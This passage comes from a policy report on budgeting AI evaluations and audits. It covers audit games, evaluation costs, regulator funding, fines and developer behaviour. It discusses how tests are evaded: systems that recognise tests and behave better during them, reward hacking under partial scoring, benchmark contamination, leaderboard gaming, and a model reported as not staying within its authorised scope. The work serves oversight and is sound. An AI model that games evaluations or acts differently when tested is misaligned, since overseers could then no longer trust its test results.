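The auditor should audit slightly more often than the threshold rate, at which applicants are indifferent between lying and telling the truth. In one of Das and colleagues' examples, the auditor's payoff is 0.25 if it audits exactly a quarter of the high claims, because the applicants may then all lie, and nearly 1.875 if it audits a tiny fraction more. They also find that adjusting the audit odds after seeing the claims does no better than keeping them fixed if each audit has a fixed price and the penalty rises no faster than the payment.

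These proofs assume that an audit always exposes a false claim, that the penalty is at least as large as the payment, and that each applicant is too small to affect the totals. The last assumption is reasonable for welfare claims or thousands of small firms using AI, but not for the handful of companies that build the most capable models.

In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) divide the audits by type of claim instead. Strategic classification is the study of scoring rules when the people being scored change the rule's inputs. In earlier models, the decision-maker could respond to an easily faked measure only by giving it less weight. In this model, the decision-maker can also check it.

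In their main example, a lender accepts applicants whose score is high enough. An applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, fake income for 0.3 or fake assets for 0.2, and loses 2 if caught faking. If the lender checks 5% of each kind of claim, faking assets costs 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 on average, so the applicant fakes them. If it checks 40%, both kinds of faking cost at least 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential. Checking 20% of asset claims and 15% of income claims is enough to make faking no cheaper than earning the credential. Asset claims need the higher rate because they are cheaper to fake.

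When applicants differ, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that the next unit of checking should go where it would change the most decisions, weighted by their value, which may not be the claim with the most faking. If the decision-maker must check everyone at the same rate, the best rate usually deters those with the most to lose but not the rest, so some remaining gaming doesn't prove that the budget is too small.

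The value of one check can also depend on which others are made. Suppose there are three ways to hide a fault, and each of three developers can use a different pair of them. Checking one way deters nobody, because each developer that could use it has an alternative. Checking two deters one developer, and checking all three deters all three. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that finding the best division is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard) when there are many ways of cheating and a hard cap on inspections. The problem becomes tractable if the regulator can buy extra inspections at a fixed price, or if there are only a few ways of cheating, as is probably true of AI evaluations.

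Their model assumes that the odds of an audit are public and that detection depends on which claims an applicant fakes but not on how much it fakes them. The second assumption is doubtful for AI, since a large difference between behaviour under test and in ordinary use should be easier to detect than a small one. If detection does depend on size, an applicant may do better to fake several claims slightly than to fake one by a lot.

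### Safety work follows the tests

In these models, the developer decides whether to cheat. But even an honest developer can shift its safety work towards whatever the regulator watches, and better questions can't prevent that.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, model this for audits that have to protect people's data. Differential privacy adds random noise to published statistics so that nobody can learn much about one person from them. Each statistic uses part of a total privacy allowance, and a larger share makes the statistic more accurate. The auditor therefore has two fixed budgets to divide, staff time for following up results and the privacy allowance, and money can't increase the privacy allowance.

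One example has three kinds of harm, each equal to 1 before any safety work. The auditor considers the first kind three times as important as each of the other two. The developer sees how the auditor divides its budgets, then chooses its safety work to minimise the sum of its exposure to the audit and the cost of that work.

| | Equal division | Division favouring the first harm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of follow-up capacity | 33% each | 60%, 20%, 20% |
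| Developer's effort on each harm | 0.18, 0.18, 0.18 | 0.38, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Harm left | 0.84, 0.84, 0.84 | 0.69, 0.95, 0.95 |
| Weighted total harm | 4.19 | 3.97 |

The developer almost stops working to reduce the two harms that the auditor watches less. The weighted total still falls by about 5%, because the harm that matters most gets the most attention, but the unweighted total rises by about 3%. If the second harm were really the one that mattered three times as much, the weighted total would be about 4.50, which is worse than under an equal division. So a regulator that isn't sure which risks matter most has a reason to spread its tests evenly.

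Burnat and Davidson prove that, in a symmetric case with two statistics, uneven observation increases the remaining harm, weighted by how poorly auditors can observe it. This holds if the less visible statistic matters at least as much as the other. In general, the effect depends on the case. In preliminary tests on artificial data, their method for finding a better division lowered this weighted harm by 5–14% when all harms mattered equally and by 20–44% when they didn't. They add that nobody is known to run AI audits under differential privacy yet.

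### Who does the testing

A regulator with a fixed budget could let developers test their own systems, or have auditors test them, and spend its own money repeating a share of the tests. How many it has to repeat depends on who does the first round and who pays for it.

Suppose that a thorough test always finds a violation, that violating saves the developer €20 million, and that the penalty is €100 million. An auditor that fails a client loses €3 million in future fees. If a repeat test shows that it passed an unsafe system, it loses its licence, which is worth €30 million. (All these figures are made up.)

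| Who tests every developer | Share the regulator must test if there are no secret payments | Share if the developer can secretly pay the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, so the regulator runs the only tests | 20% | not applicable |
| The developer, with double the penalty for a false report | 10% | not applicable |
| An auditor that the developer chooses and pays | 10% | 18% |
| An auditor that the regulator assigns and pays from a common fund | just above 0 | 15% |

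Without secret payments, an auditor that depends on its client for fees is honest only if 30 times the chance of a repeat test is at least 3, which means a chance of at least 10%. An assigned auditor loses nothing by being honest, so almost any risk of a repeat test is enough to keep it honest. Secret payments remove most of the advantage of assigning auditors. The developer then has to compensate the auditor for its risk and bear its own, and violating becomes unprofitable only when the two risks add up to 20. At that point an auditor saves the regulator very little testing, and the money might be better spent on investigating links between auditors and developers.

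The best evidence on auditor payment comes from a two-year field experiment on environmental audits of industrial plants in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012). Under the existing rules, which still applied to the control plants, each plant chose its auditor and paid it directly. For the treatment plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool, and had a random selection of the auditors' readings checked by a second measurement.

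Duflo and colleagues found that the existing system was largely corrupt, with auditors systematically reporting emissions just below the legal limit when the true emissions were typically higher. Under the new rules, auditors reported more truthfully. According to a Harvard Business School summary for managers, audits were 80% more likely to give a falsely rosy picture when the factory selected and paid the auditor, and factories under the new rules improved their performance over time. Duflo and Greenstone's other Indian experiment, which doubled the number of inspections, had much less effect on compliance. This suggests that a regulator with a limited budget might gain more from fixing the audits it already has than from ordering more of them.

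The three rule changes were introduced together, so the experiment measures their combined effect and can't show whether random assignment alone would have worked. The reform may also be harder to copy in AI. A second technician can measure the same chimney, but few organisations can test the most capable models, and random assignment does little if there are only two or three auditors, who all know they will soon work with the same developers again.

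AI auditing currently resembles the old system in Gujarat. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. The four grades are self-review, review by a second team under the same managers, review by a separate organisation that the developer pays, and review by an auditor that somebody else appoints and pays and that has enforceable rights of access. Most outside audits of algorithms are in the third grade. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods before staff can move between auditors and developers, limits on selling other services to audited firms, and disclosure of financial ties. These measures are standard in finance, but they mostly leave the developer to choose and pay its auditor, which is the arrangement the Indian experiment changed.

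Auditors can also lack technical independence. *Who Audits Whom* warns that an auditor that uses the same underlying AI model as the system it audits is likely to share its blind spots. Suppose two checks each miss a fault 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it 1% of the time. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, both miss it 5.5% of the time, so money spent on the second check catches half as many of the faults that the first one missed.

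### Paying auditors for what they find

A common fund could pay auditors a bounty for each unsafe system they catch. Bova and co-authors' *Both eyes open* (2023) compares bounties with "vigilant incentives", under which the government pays every auditor but takes the money back if it discovers wrongdoing that the auditor should have prevented. The paper is a theoretical model of private regulators that can do high-quality or low-quality work.

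The difference is clearest for a developer that behaves safely only when its auditor is thorough. Suppose thorough work costs the auditor €2 million and either payment is €4 million. A bounty gives the auditor no reason to be thorough, because the developer complies when the auditor is thorough and a careless auditor finds nothing, so it earns no bounty either way. With a vigilant payment, a thorough auditor keeps the €4 million, while a careless one loses it whenever the government discovers the developer's violation. Thorough work is then worthwhile if the government would discover at least half of such violations.

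Without government monitoring, an auditor could collect the payment for doing nothing. The regulator therefore has to keep some of the budget for its own tests, as it does when it repeats auditors' tests.

Some AI evaluators earn money from the firms they rank, and Dave and colleagues modeled this in a small side study of their simulated market. Developers could pay the evaluator for extra submissions and early access, and publish the best score from up to ten attempts. In two paired runs with language models as decision-makers, the gap between published scores and user satisfaction widened slightly, and average spending on safety fell slightly. Market concentration fell in those runs but rose in 30 runs with rule-based decision-makers, and Dave and colleagues treat neither effect as established. As a real example, they cite Meta, which privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public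 leaderboard, before releasing Llama 4.

The effect of repeated attempts is more certain than the simulation results because it can be calculated directly. If a test wrongly passes an unsafe system 1% of the time and its errors are independent, the system has a 9.6% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

### Sharing out the allowed mistakes

A regulator that lets failed systems come back must divide an error budget as well as a financial one. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, simulates developers that withdraw a system and reapply up to 24 times. To pass, a system must show in 400 trials that its failure rate is below 5%. About 70% of the systems that come back fail 2% of the time and deserve to pass, while the rest fail exactly 5% of the time and do not deserve to pass.

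The halving rule halves the permitted chance of a false pass with each attempt. The reset rule keeps that chance the same for every attempt. The investing rule, known in statistics as alpha-investing, raises the permitted chance when a system passes and lowers it when the system fails.

| Rule | Chance of at least one false pass in 24 attempts | Approximate share of passes that are false | Share of acceptable systems that pass |
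|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 1% | 0.3% | 21% |
| Reset | 23% | 1.6% | 94% |
| Investing | 34% | 2.7% | 92% |

deVadoss treats the choice between halving and investing as a trade-off and leaves it to policymakers. Halving limits the chance of any false pass but ends up shutting out acceptable systems. Investing keeps letting them through and limits only the share of passes that are false. Resetting gives no guarantee over a series of attempts, although in this simulation it did better than investing in every column. Investing is the safer rule if most of the returning systems are bad, because its limit still holds.

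The paper also specifies who makes each decision. The developer declares where its system will operate and is penalised if real use differs. In the simulation, developers without this penalty exaggerated the easy uses, and systems that should have failed passed 46% of the time. A heavy penalty cut this to 0.2%. An independent judge picks a secret random sample of real cases and decides afterwards which were failures. This helps against systems that recognise tests. Suppose a system fails 6% of the time, but always recognises a separate test and cuts its failures there by 60%. It passes that test 74% of the time and the secret sample 0.2% of the time. All these figures come from invented data, and deVadoss warns that a developer that controls the judging can corrupt the whole scheme.

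Groups of users can also need separate budgets. If a system fails 15% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of users, and 2% of the time for everyone else, an overall audit of 400 cases will still pass it 85% of the time. By deVadoss's calculation, a guarantee for that group requires 312 cases from it, so an audit that samples users in proportion to their numbers would need 31,200 cases. A regulator that can identify the group in advance could save most of the cost of that audit by testing 312 cases from the group directly.

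The regulator can leave part of the division to the developer. If it limits the total chance of a false pass across all of a firm's systems to 5%, the limit holds however the firm splits the 5% among them. A firm with ten systems might use 4% on its main product and share the remaining 1% among the other nine. The regulator has to know which firm is behind each system, because otherwise a developer could set up a new subsidiary for every release and get a new 5% each time.

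## What AI evaluations cost and what regulators can spend and fine

The example budgets so far use invented prices and penalties. Regulators and evaluators have published real figures for some of these, and by late 2026 there are enough to make a rough calculation for one large developer.

### The price of running a test

Running a hard test on one AI system can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 unsolved mathematics problems that an AI system must prove or disprove in a form a computer can check. Epoch AI gave each system one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. A full run for one system cost about $20,000. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and the other four systems solved none.

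Every failed attempt used up its budget. The same would happen in a regulator's tests for dangerous abilities, so a system that can't do the dangerous task would cost the most to test.

Epoch AI then spent over $220,000 letting the same system, GPT-6 Astra, try again with larger budgets and different set-ups. By the end, it had solved five of the 68 problems. The cheapest solutions to the three extra problems cost $363, $405 and $617, all above the original $300 limit. If these had been dangerous abilities, a regulator that stopped at $300 would have missed them, while a well-funded criminal might have found them.

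Checking the answers was cheap because a program did it. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, contrast this with First Proof, a project where thirty experts graded 39 written proofs and the grading has to be repeated for every new system. Many safety tests are closer to First Proof, because someone has to judge whether an answer would help an attacker.

Tests also become less useful over time. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, less than three months after Epoch AI chose them. One OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs accounted for many of the 17.

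Simpler tests cost much less. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 21,730 runs of AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps) for about $40,000, or less than $2 a run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of roughly $800 to run one agent on eight benchmarks. Longer tasks cost more because the agent reads files, runs commands and revises its work at every step. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes how these costs compound across a set of tasks. One pass through a long software benchmark cost over $2,200 for the most expensive of three models. A regulator testing several versions of a system, or several ways of drawing out its abilities, would pay for a new pass each time.

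Whether testing is getting cheaper depends on which systems the regulator tests. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined benchmark results with historical prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year, but the price of running the best available model rose by a factor of three to eighteen. That price rose because the newest models used far more text, even though each unit of text got cheaper.

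A regulator mostly has to test the newest models, so it faces the rising price. If the price of a $20,000 test tripled every year, the test would cost $180,000 after two years, and if the price rose eighteenfold every year, it would cost about $6.5 million. The eighteenfold rate comes from a handful of record-setting models, so it is a weak basis for a budget, but a regulator with a fixed annual sum could still have to test less each year. Checking whether a smaller developer has reached last year's danger level should get cheaper.

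Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that costs are rising because models now complete longer tasks. It estimates that a frontier model costs roughly 3% as much as a person on tasks that it completes in half of its attempts, and that this share hasn't grown. On that view, the main expense in an evaluation is paying people.

### Experts, baselines and trials

Comparing AI models with humans is expensive because the evaluator has to pay skilled people for every hour a task takes. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models design experiments, using eight private research tasks, and recruited 24 experts for comparison. An expert's run cost $9,123 on average, including computer time and salary at $119 an hour, compared with $282 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

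If each expert made one run, the human comparison cost about $219,000. Opus 5.5 attempted seven of the tasks six times each, at a cost of about $11,800. If the tasks stay secret, an evaluator pays for the human comparison only once and can spread the cost over many systems. Writing the tasks took an estimated 30 hours each, which adds about $29,000 at the same salary.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports more than 800 measurements of how long METR's tasks take people, totalling 2,529 hours. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a co-author of the METR paper said the measurements cost over $150,000, which is at least $59 an hour, and that writing good new tasks is very expensive. METR has since added longer tasks, but METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more and estimated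 the rest. Measured human times are therefore scarcer for long tasks, on which the newest systems are hardest to judge.

Few prices for expert red-teaming are public. At *TasteVal*'s rate of $119 an hour, for example, ten specialists working for four weeks would cost about $190,000.

A randomised trial of misuse is probably the most expensive kind of test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. The trial ran for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions in a biosafety laboratory. It had 153 participants, according to an organiser's account published by METR (2026). If all had attended every session, they would have worked almost 24,000 hours. Paying them an assumed $30 an hour would have cost about $700,000, excluding the laboratory and its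 staff.

Money may not be the main obstacle to running more trials. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* names talent, especially people who can run operations well, as the main barrier. It recommends running a trial every six months, separate from the release of any particular model, because long studies don't fit commercial schedules. A regulator could therefore use a trial to check whether its cheaper tests predict real danger, but could hardly run one before each approval. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, helped fund the AI-biology trial and had a seat on its advisory board, though funders had no authority over the design.

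### Budgets and staff

Britain's AI Security Institute has the largest published budget of any public evaluator. It reports funding of £66 million per financial year and a technical staff of more than 100.

The US equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has far less funding. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a request for more from members of Congress, gives its allocation last year as $10 million. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and NIST (2026) planned to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year, subject to approval by Congress.

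Outside estimates of what CAISI needs are much higher. The think tank IFP itemised the tasks the government has given the centre and reached a total of up to $84 million. Developing evaluations and standards accounts for $24.6 million of that, compared with $13.7 million for monitoring AI and running evaluations. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year.

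The EU's AI Office can fine developers, but it has few staff. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 staff in the two units responsible for compliance and for the most advanced models, and about 40 more posts expected in 2027 would bring the total to about 111. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the policy organisation Pour Demain for at least 160 supervisory staff for general-purpose models by 2030. Contractors can build the office's tests, but its own staff have to interpret the results and defend any decision in court.

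### Fines on the books

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a developer that breaks the rules, refuses access for an evaluation, or gives the Commission misleading information. The Commission can therefore fine a developer as much for refusing a test as for failing it. A developer that lies to pass the test commits a second offence, which makes some kinds of evasion riskier.

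The Commission seems to have started with its mildest power. Forkast, a trade news site, reported that the AI Office sent formal information requests to more than 30 providers on 29 August and that it issued no fines in the first 32 days. With 71 staff, the office has just over two people for each of those providers.

American penalties are much smaller. New York's RAISE Act sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has yet paid a fine under it. Illinois's SB 315 uses audits, which could raise the chance of detection without raising the regulator's own spending if the auditors have reason to report what they find. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 also provides for outside auditors, but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so its F in the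 model is zero, apart from any damage to a company's reputation.

### The formula with real figures

A developer that can't evade complies if p × F ≥ c. The law sets a maximum for F but doesn't set p or c. For a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, an assumed round number for a large AI company, the EU's cap is €600 million.

Developers don't publish how much they save by skipping safety work, c, so its value here is a guess. A hundred safety staff at an assumed €300,000 each would cost €30 million a year. Delaying a release could cost more. If a new model adds 10% to sales, a month's delay would lose about €167 million in revenue. A range of €20–200 million for c seems reasonable, with a central value of €100 million.

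In the middle case, the developer complies if it thinks the chance of being caught and fined in full is at least 100/600, or about 17%. Within the next table's ranges, the combination most favourable to compliance is a saving of €20 million and a turnover of €60 billion, which lowers this threshold to 1.1%. In the least favourable combination, a saving of €200 million and a turnover of €5 billion, the developer violates even if it is certain to be caught and fined in full.

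The table turns these probabilities into a budget using the earlier made-up detection curve, 1 − exp(−m/5). Each row changes one value from the middle case, and each new value is an assumption.

| Change from the middle case | Detection probability needed | Evaluation budget needed (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 0.9 |
| Saving c is €20 million | 3% | 0.2 |
| Saving c is €200 million | 33% | 2.0 |
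| Turnover is €60 billion | 6% | 0.3 |
| Turnover is €5 billion | 67% | 5.5 |
| Detection costs ten times as much | 17% | 9.1 |
| Evasion costs €5 million and leaves φ = 0.25 | 63% | 5.0 |
| Evasion costs €5 million and leaves φ = 0.15 | more than 100% | no budget works |
| The fine is a tenth of the cap | more than 100% | no budget works |

The remaining detection share, φ, matters most. Changing the saving or the turnover alone leaves a threshold that a regulator could afford, but if φ falls below about 0.16, no amount of testing deters the developer. Too small a fine has the same effect, but the Commission can choose the size of the fine, subject to review by the courts, and can't choose how well developers hide.

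The Commission can also restrict access to the market. If the EU accounts for a fifth of the developer's sales (another assumption), a three-month ban would cost the developer €1 billion in revenue. Adding this to the fine raises F to €1.6 billion, so deterrence remains possible until φ falls to about 0.06. The threat of a ban may therefore deter developers more than the fine does, if they believe that the Commission would ban a product that millions of Europeans rely on.

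New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, so under the formula it can't deter a developer that saves more than that, however good the tests are. To deter such a developer, the state would have to rely on bad publicity, lost customers or lawsuits.

The €0.9 million in the first row is close to what a thorough evaluation might cost. One run of an expensive benchmark ($20,000), a human comparison ($219,000), a month of red-teaming ($190,000) and the participants' time in a trial ($700,000) add up to about $1.1 million. Nobody has measured the chance that such a package would catch an unsafe system, so the curve that connects m to p is invented. If detection costs ten times what the curve assumes, deterring one developer costs €9.1 million, nearly as much as CAISI's whole allocation last year.

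Nobody has measured φ either, although that would be fairly cheap. An evaluator could take twenty systems it knows to be unsafe, have a team disguise them, and run a $20,000 test on each. If the test catches every undisguised version, the experiment would cost $400,000 plus the team's time and estimate φ with a typical error of about ten percentage points. The estimate would probably be too high, because a developer knows its own system better than the team does and has far more at stake.

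### Charging the firms that are tested

Other regulators charge firms to review their products. The US Food and Drug Administration charged about $4.7 million for a new drug application with clinical data in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, and fees pay for roughly two-thirds of its work on human drugs. If an AI regulator charged €9.1 million, the most expensive case in the table that still works, the fee would be less than 0.05% of the assumed developer's turnover. Small developers would need a lower fee or a waiver. The FDA waives the fee for some small companies' first application.

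A fee can fund the tests, and it also makes applying with an unsafe system more expensive. If approval is worth €10 billion, increasing the cost of applying from €1 million to €5 million raises the highest acceptable false-pass rate from 0.01% to 0.05%.

Fees can also push a regulator to decide quickly. The FDA negotiates its fee programme with the drug industry every five years, and in return it commits to deadlines for reviewing applications. An AI regulator under the same arrangement might feel pressure to decide before finishing its most informative tests if they took eight weeks. The problem is milder than when an auditor depends on one client, because a drug company that dislikes the FDA's verdict can't take its fee to another regulator.

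The EU already charges supervisory fees in a sector closer to AI. Under its Digital Services Act, the Commission charges very large online platforms for their supervision, up to 0.05% of worldwide annual net income. For an AI developer with profits of €2 billion, the same cap would be €1 million, just enough for the middle case. A developer losing money would pay nothing, however dangerous its systems were, so turnover would be a better basis for an AI fee.

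### Jones's estimate of what society should spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk can be justified, even if future generations are given no weight. US policymakers commonly value preventing one death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per person. Jones also compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

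For the United States, 1% of GDP is about $300 billion, roughly 27,000 times CAISI's budget. That ratio doesn't measure how underfunded evaluation is, because Jones's figure covers anything that lowers the risk, including AI safety research and developers' own safety work. In the enforcement model, c is the developer's safety work. A regulator that spends €0.9 million to make a developer spend €100 million raises society's spending on safety by €100.9 million, nearly all of it paid by the developer.

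His answer also depends on how much risk each dollar removes. For AI in general, that is as uncertain as p(m) and φ are for evaluations. If spending removes very little risk, a large budget is wasteful even when the danger is enormous. Likewise, when φ is 0.15 in the table, no testing budget deters the developer, whether the harm is €50 million or the end of civilisation.

Jones's argument applies more directly to testing to learn about risks, where the best budget grows with the square root of the cost of being wrong. If mistakes are a hundred times as costly as a regulator assumed, it should spend ten times as much on this testing.

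## What the models assume about developers

The regulator's budget also depends on how developers behave, so better figures for prices and fines would not settle it. The models make six assumptions about this behaviour. In the running example, skipping the safety work saves the developer €20 million, and the penalty is €100 million. Evasion costs €5 million and cuts the probability of detection to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. With these figures, the regulator needs a budget of €4.58 million. The table drops one assumption at a time, and every change in it is invented.

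| Assumption | What happens instead | Budget needed (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| All six hold | | 4.58 |
| The developer knows the detection probability | It believes the probability is half the true one | no budget works |
| | It believes the probability is one and a half times the true one | 2.55 |
| The developer knows whether its system is dangerous | It sees an 80% chance of danger if it skips the work | 6.93 |
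| The developer wants release above all | An unsafe release would cost it €8 million, caught or not | 1.64 |
| The developer acts alone | Complying while rivals evade costs it another €8 million in sales | 12.63 |
| Evasion is deliberate | Training fits the system to the test at no cost | 8.05 |
| The developer pays the whole penalty and loses nothing else | It expects to pay 70% of the penalty, four years late | no budget works |
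| | It also loses €30 million in reputation when caught | 3.10 |

### Knowing the odds

The deterrence threshold, Becker's case for heavy fines and the inspection game all assume that a developer compares expected costs and knows its chance of getting caught. A large AI company can hire people to make the comparison, but its chance of getting caught is harder to find because nobody has measured it.

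A regulator could try its tests on deliberately unsafe systems and publish the results. That would deter developers that had underestimated the tests, but it would encourage those that had overestimated them. Publishing only the good results wouldn't work for long, since developers would learn to assume that unpublished results were bad.

The people who build a test can also be wrong about it. In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, after three engineers had reviewed each candidate problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of them, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of the 138 had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. That is about 82 problems,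 or 16% of the whole benchmark.

OpenAI recommended that developers use another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

Some of the broken tasks rejected correct work, while others checked so little that incomplete work passed. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even on the lower count of broken tasks, only 72.6% of the tasks were sound, so at least 7.7 points of the top score must have come from broken ones. Many companies used these public benchmarks. A regulator's secret tests would get much less outside checking, so their error rates could stay unknown for longer.

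### Knowing what it has built

Most of the approval models assume that firms know whether their product is good. Shi and colleagues found that without this assumption, the regulator needs a lower false-pass rate.

In the enforcement example, the assumption matters if the regulator can punish a developer only when its system turns out to be dangerous. A developer that sees an 80% chance of danger discounts the penalty by a fifth, which raises the required budget to €6.93 million. If it puts the chance at 60% or less, no budget is enough. The regulator can avoid this discount by penalising skipped work whether or not the system proves dangerous.

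AI developers do seem to learn about their systems late. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI would be unlikely to have planned the release if it had known this from the start.

### Holding a release back

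The shelved release also counts against the assumption that developers want approval above all. In most of the approval models, a developer gains from approval and loses nothing if its product harms someone. Such a developer would have looked for a way to release GPT-6.1 Astra anyway.

OpenAI may have worried about the harm, about lawsuits, or about selling a product that didn't do as it was told. All of these make an unsafe release costly to the developer even if no regulator catches it, and even a small cost of this kind can greatly reduce the budget the regulator needs. If releasing an unsafe system costs the developer €8 million, skipping the safety work saves it a net €12 million, and the required budget falls from €4.58 million to €1.64 million. If the cost is €15 million or more, evasion is never worthwhile, and a budget of about €250,000 is enough.

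A regulator can't tell from one case how large this cost usually is. Outsiders are more likely to hear about a withheld release, because it makes news, than about a system released despite worrying results. A company that shelves a public release can also still use the system internally, a possibility the approval models leave out.

### Rivals

The single-developer models leave out competition, which AI developers openly say affects their safety decisions. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped the pledge and, under its new policy, would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

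As in the fuel-economy case, the budget needed to keep a developer honest depends on what its rivals do. The regulator needs €4.58 million if the rivals comply, and €12.63 million if they evade and the honest developer loses €8 million in sales.

At any budget between the two, the market can settle in either state. A regulator that spends €6 million per developer might see full compliance or none, depending on how the industry started out. It would do best to spend heavily until developers comply, then cut back. Spending moderately from the start could leave it with widespread evasion for years.

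Competition can also increase spending on safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, one company supplies an AI model to several competing firms, which pay for the accidents it causes. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from the others, so competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. The supplier may spend too little, because it doesn't receive the full value of a safer model. Minimum safety standards raise spending, but strict ones cut profits and could drive the supplier out of the market.

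This may not apply to a race between the largest developers. The main model has only one supplier, and it covers everyday errors that harm the customer, such as bad advice. Customers would have little reason to pay for safety against a catastrophe that harmed strangers.

### Test-fitting that nobody planned

In the enforcement models, a developer decides to evade and pays to do so. But a developer can also fit a model to a test by accident, because developers train on huge amounts of public text and code that may contain the benchmark questions and answers.

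SWE-bench Verified takes its problems from public software projects. To find out whether models had seen them, OpenAI had one of its models prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over up to 15 exchanges per problem. For at least some problems, all three could reproduce the official fix or details of the problem's text word for word. The prompting model had access to the answers, so OpenAI ran a second check on the strongest cases to make sure the prompts hadn't revealed too much.

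Exposure of this kind can change scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning referred to release notes containing a detail that the problem had left out. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points, while the best score on the benchmark had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months. The comparison only gives a sense of scale, since the model may have solved some of the 31 without relying on such exposure.

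OpenAI might have gained from discrediting the benchmark. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that contamination can make a company's rivals look better, especially open-source ones. But OpenAI's own model was also contaminated, and the company published examples that others could check.

If fitting costs nothing and happens whatever the developer decides, an open violator benefits from it too. The regulator then catches only a quarter of the violators it would otherwise catch, and the required budget rises to €8.05 million. A fine for evasion wouldn't change this, because no developer chose to evade. The regulator could instead use questions that have never been public, or require developers to keep known tests out of their training data.

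Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that training has a similar side effect even without leaked questions. They prove that because an AI system has limited capacity and gets training feedback on only some aspects of its work, it tends to put too little effort into the aspects that nobody scores. For example, if the people who rate its answers can't always tell a correct answer from a pleasing one, the system will learn to please.

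The paper predicts that the problem will grow as systems use more tools, because tools also interact in pairs. If every pair matters, a system with 10 tools has 55 things to check and one with 100 tools has 5,050. An evaluator that ran five checks per tool would cover 91% of the things to check in the smaller system and 10% in the larger one. The paper is purely theoretical, and how many pairs matter in practice is an open question, but it explains how a developer could neglect untested dangers without intending to.

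### Evidence of gaming by developers

The best-documented case of AI developers adapting to a test involves Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combines records of about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. The researchers also collected their own sample of comparisons from January to March 2025 to identify models that companies were testing privately.

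The researchers found that Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard and another 16 on a leaderboard for images. Google had 10 on the main one. Developers didn't have to publish the scores of all the versions they tested.

To see what a developer could gain from this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four models from other companies or laboratories scored in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap could easily be luck, but a developer that publishes only the better score still benefits from it. If 27 identical copies had errors of that size, the best score would be about 21 points too high on average. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097.

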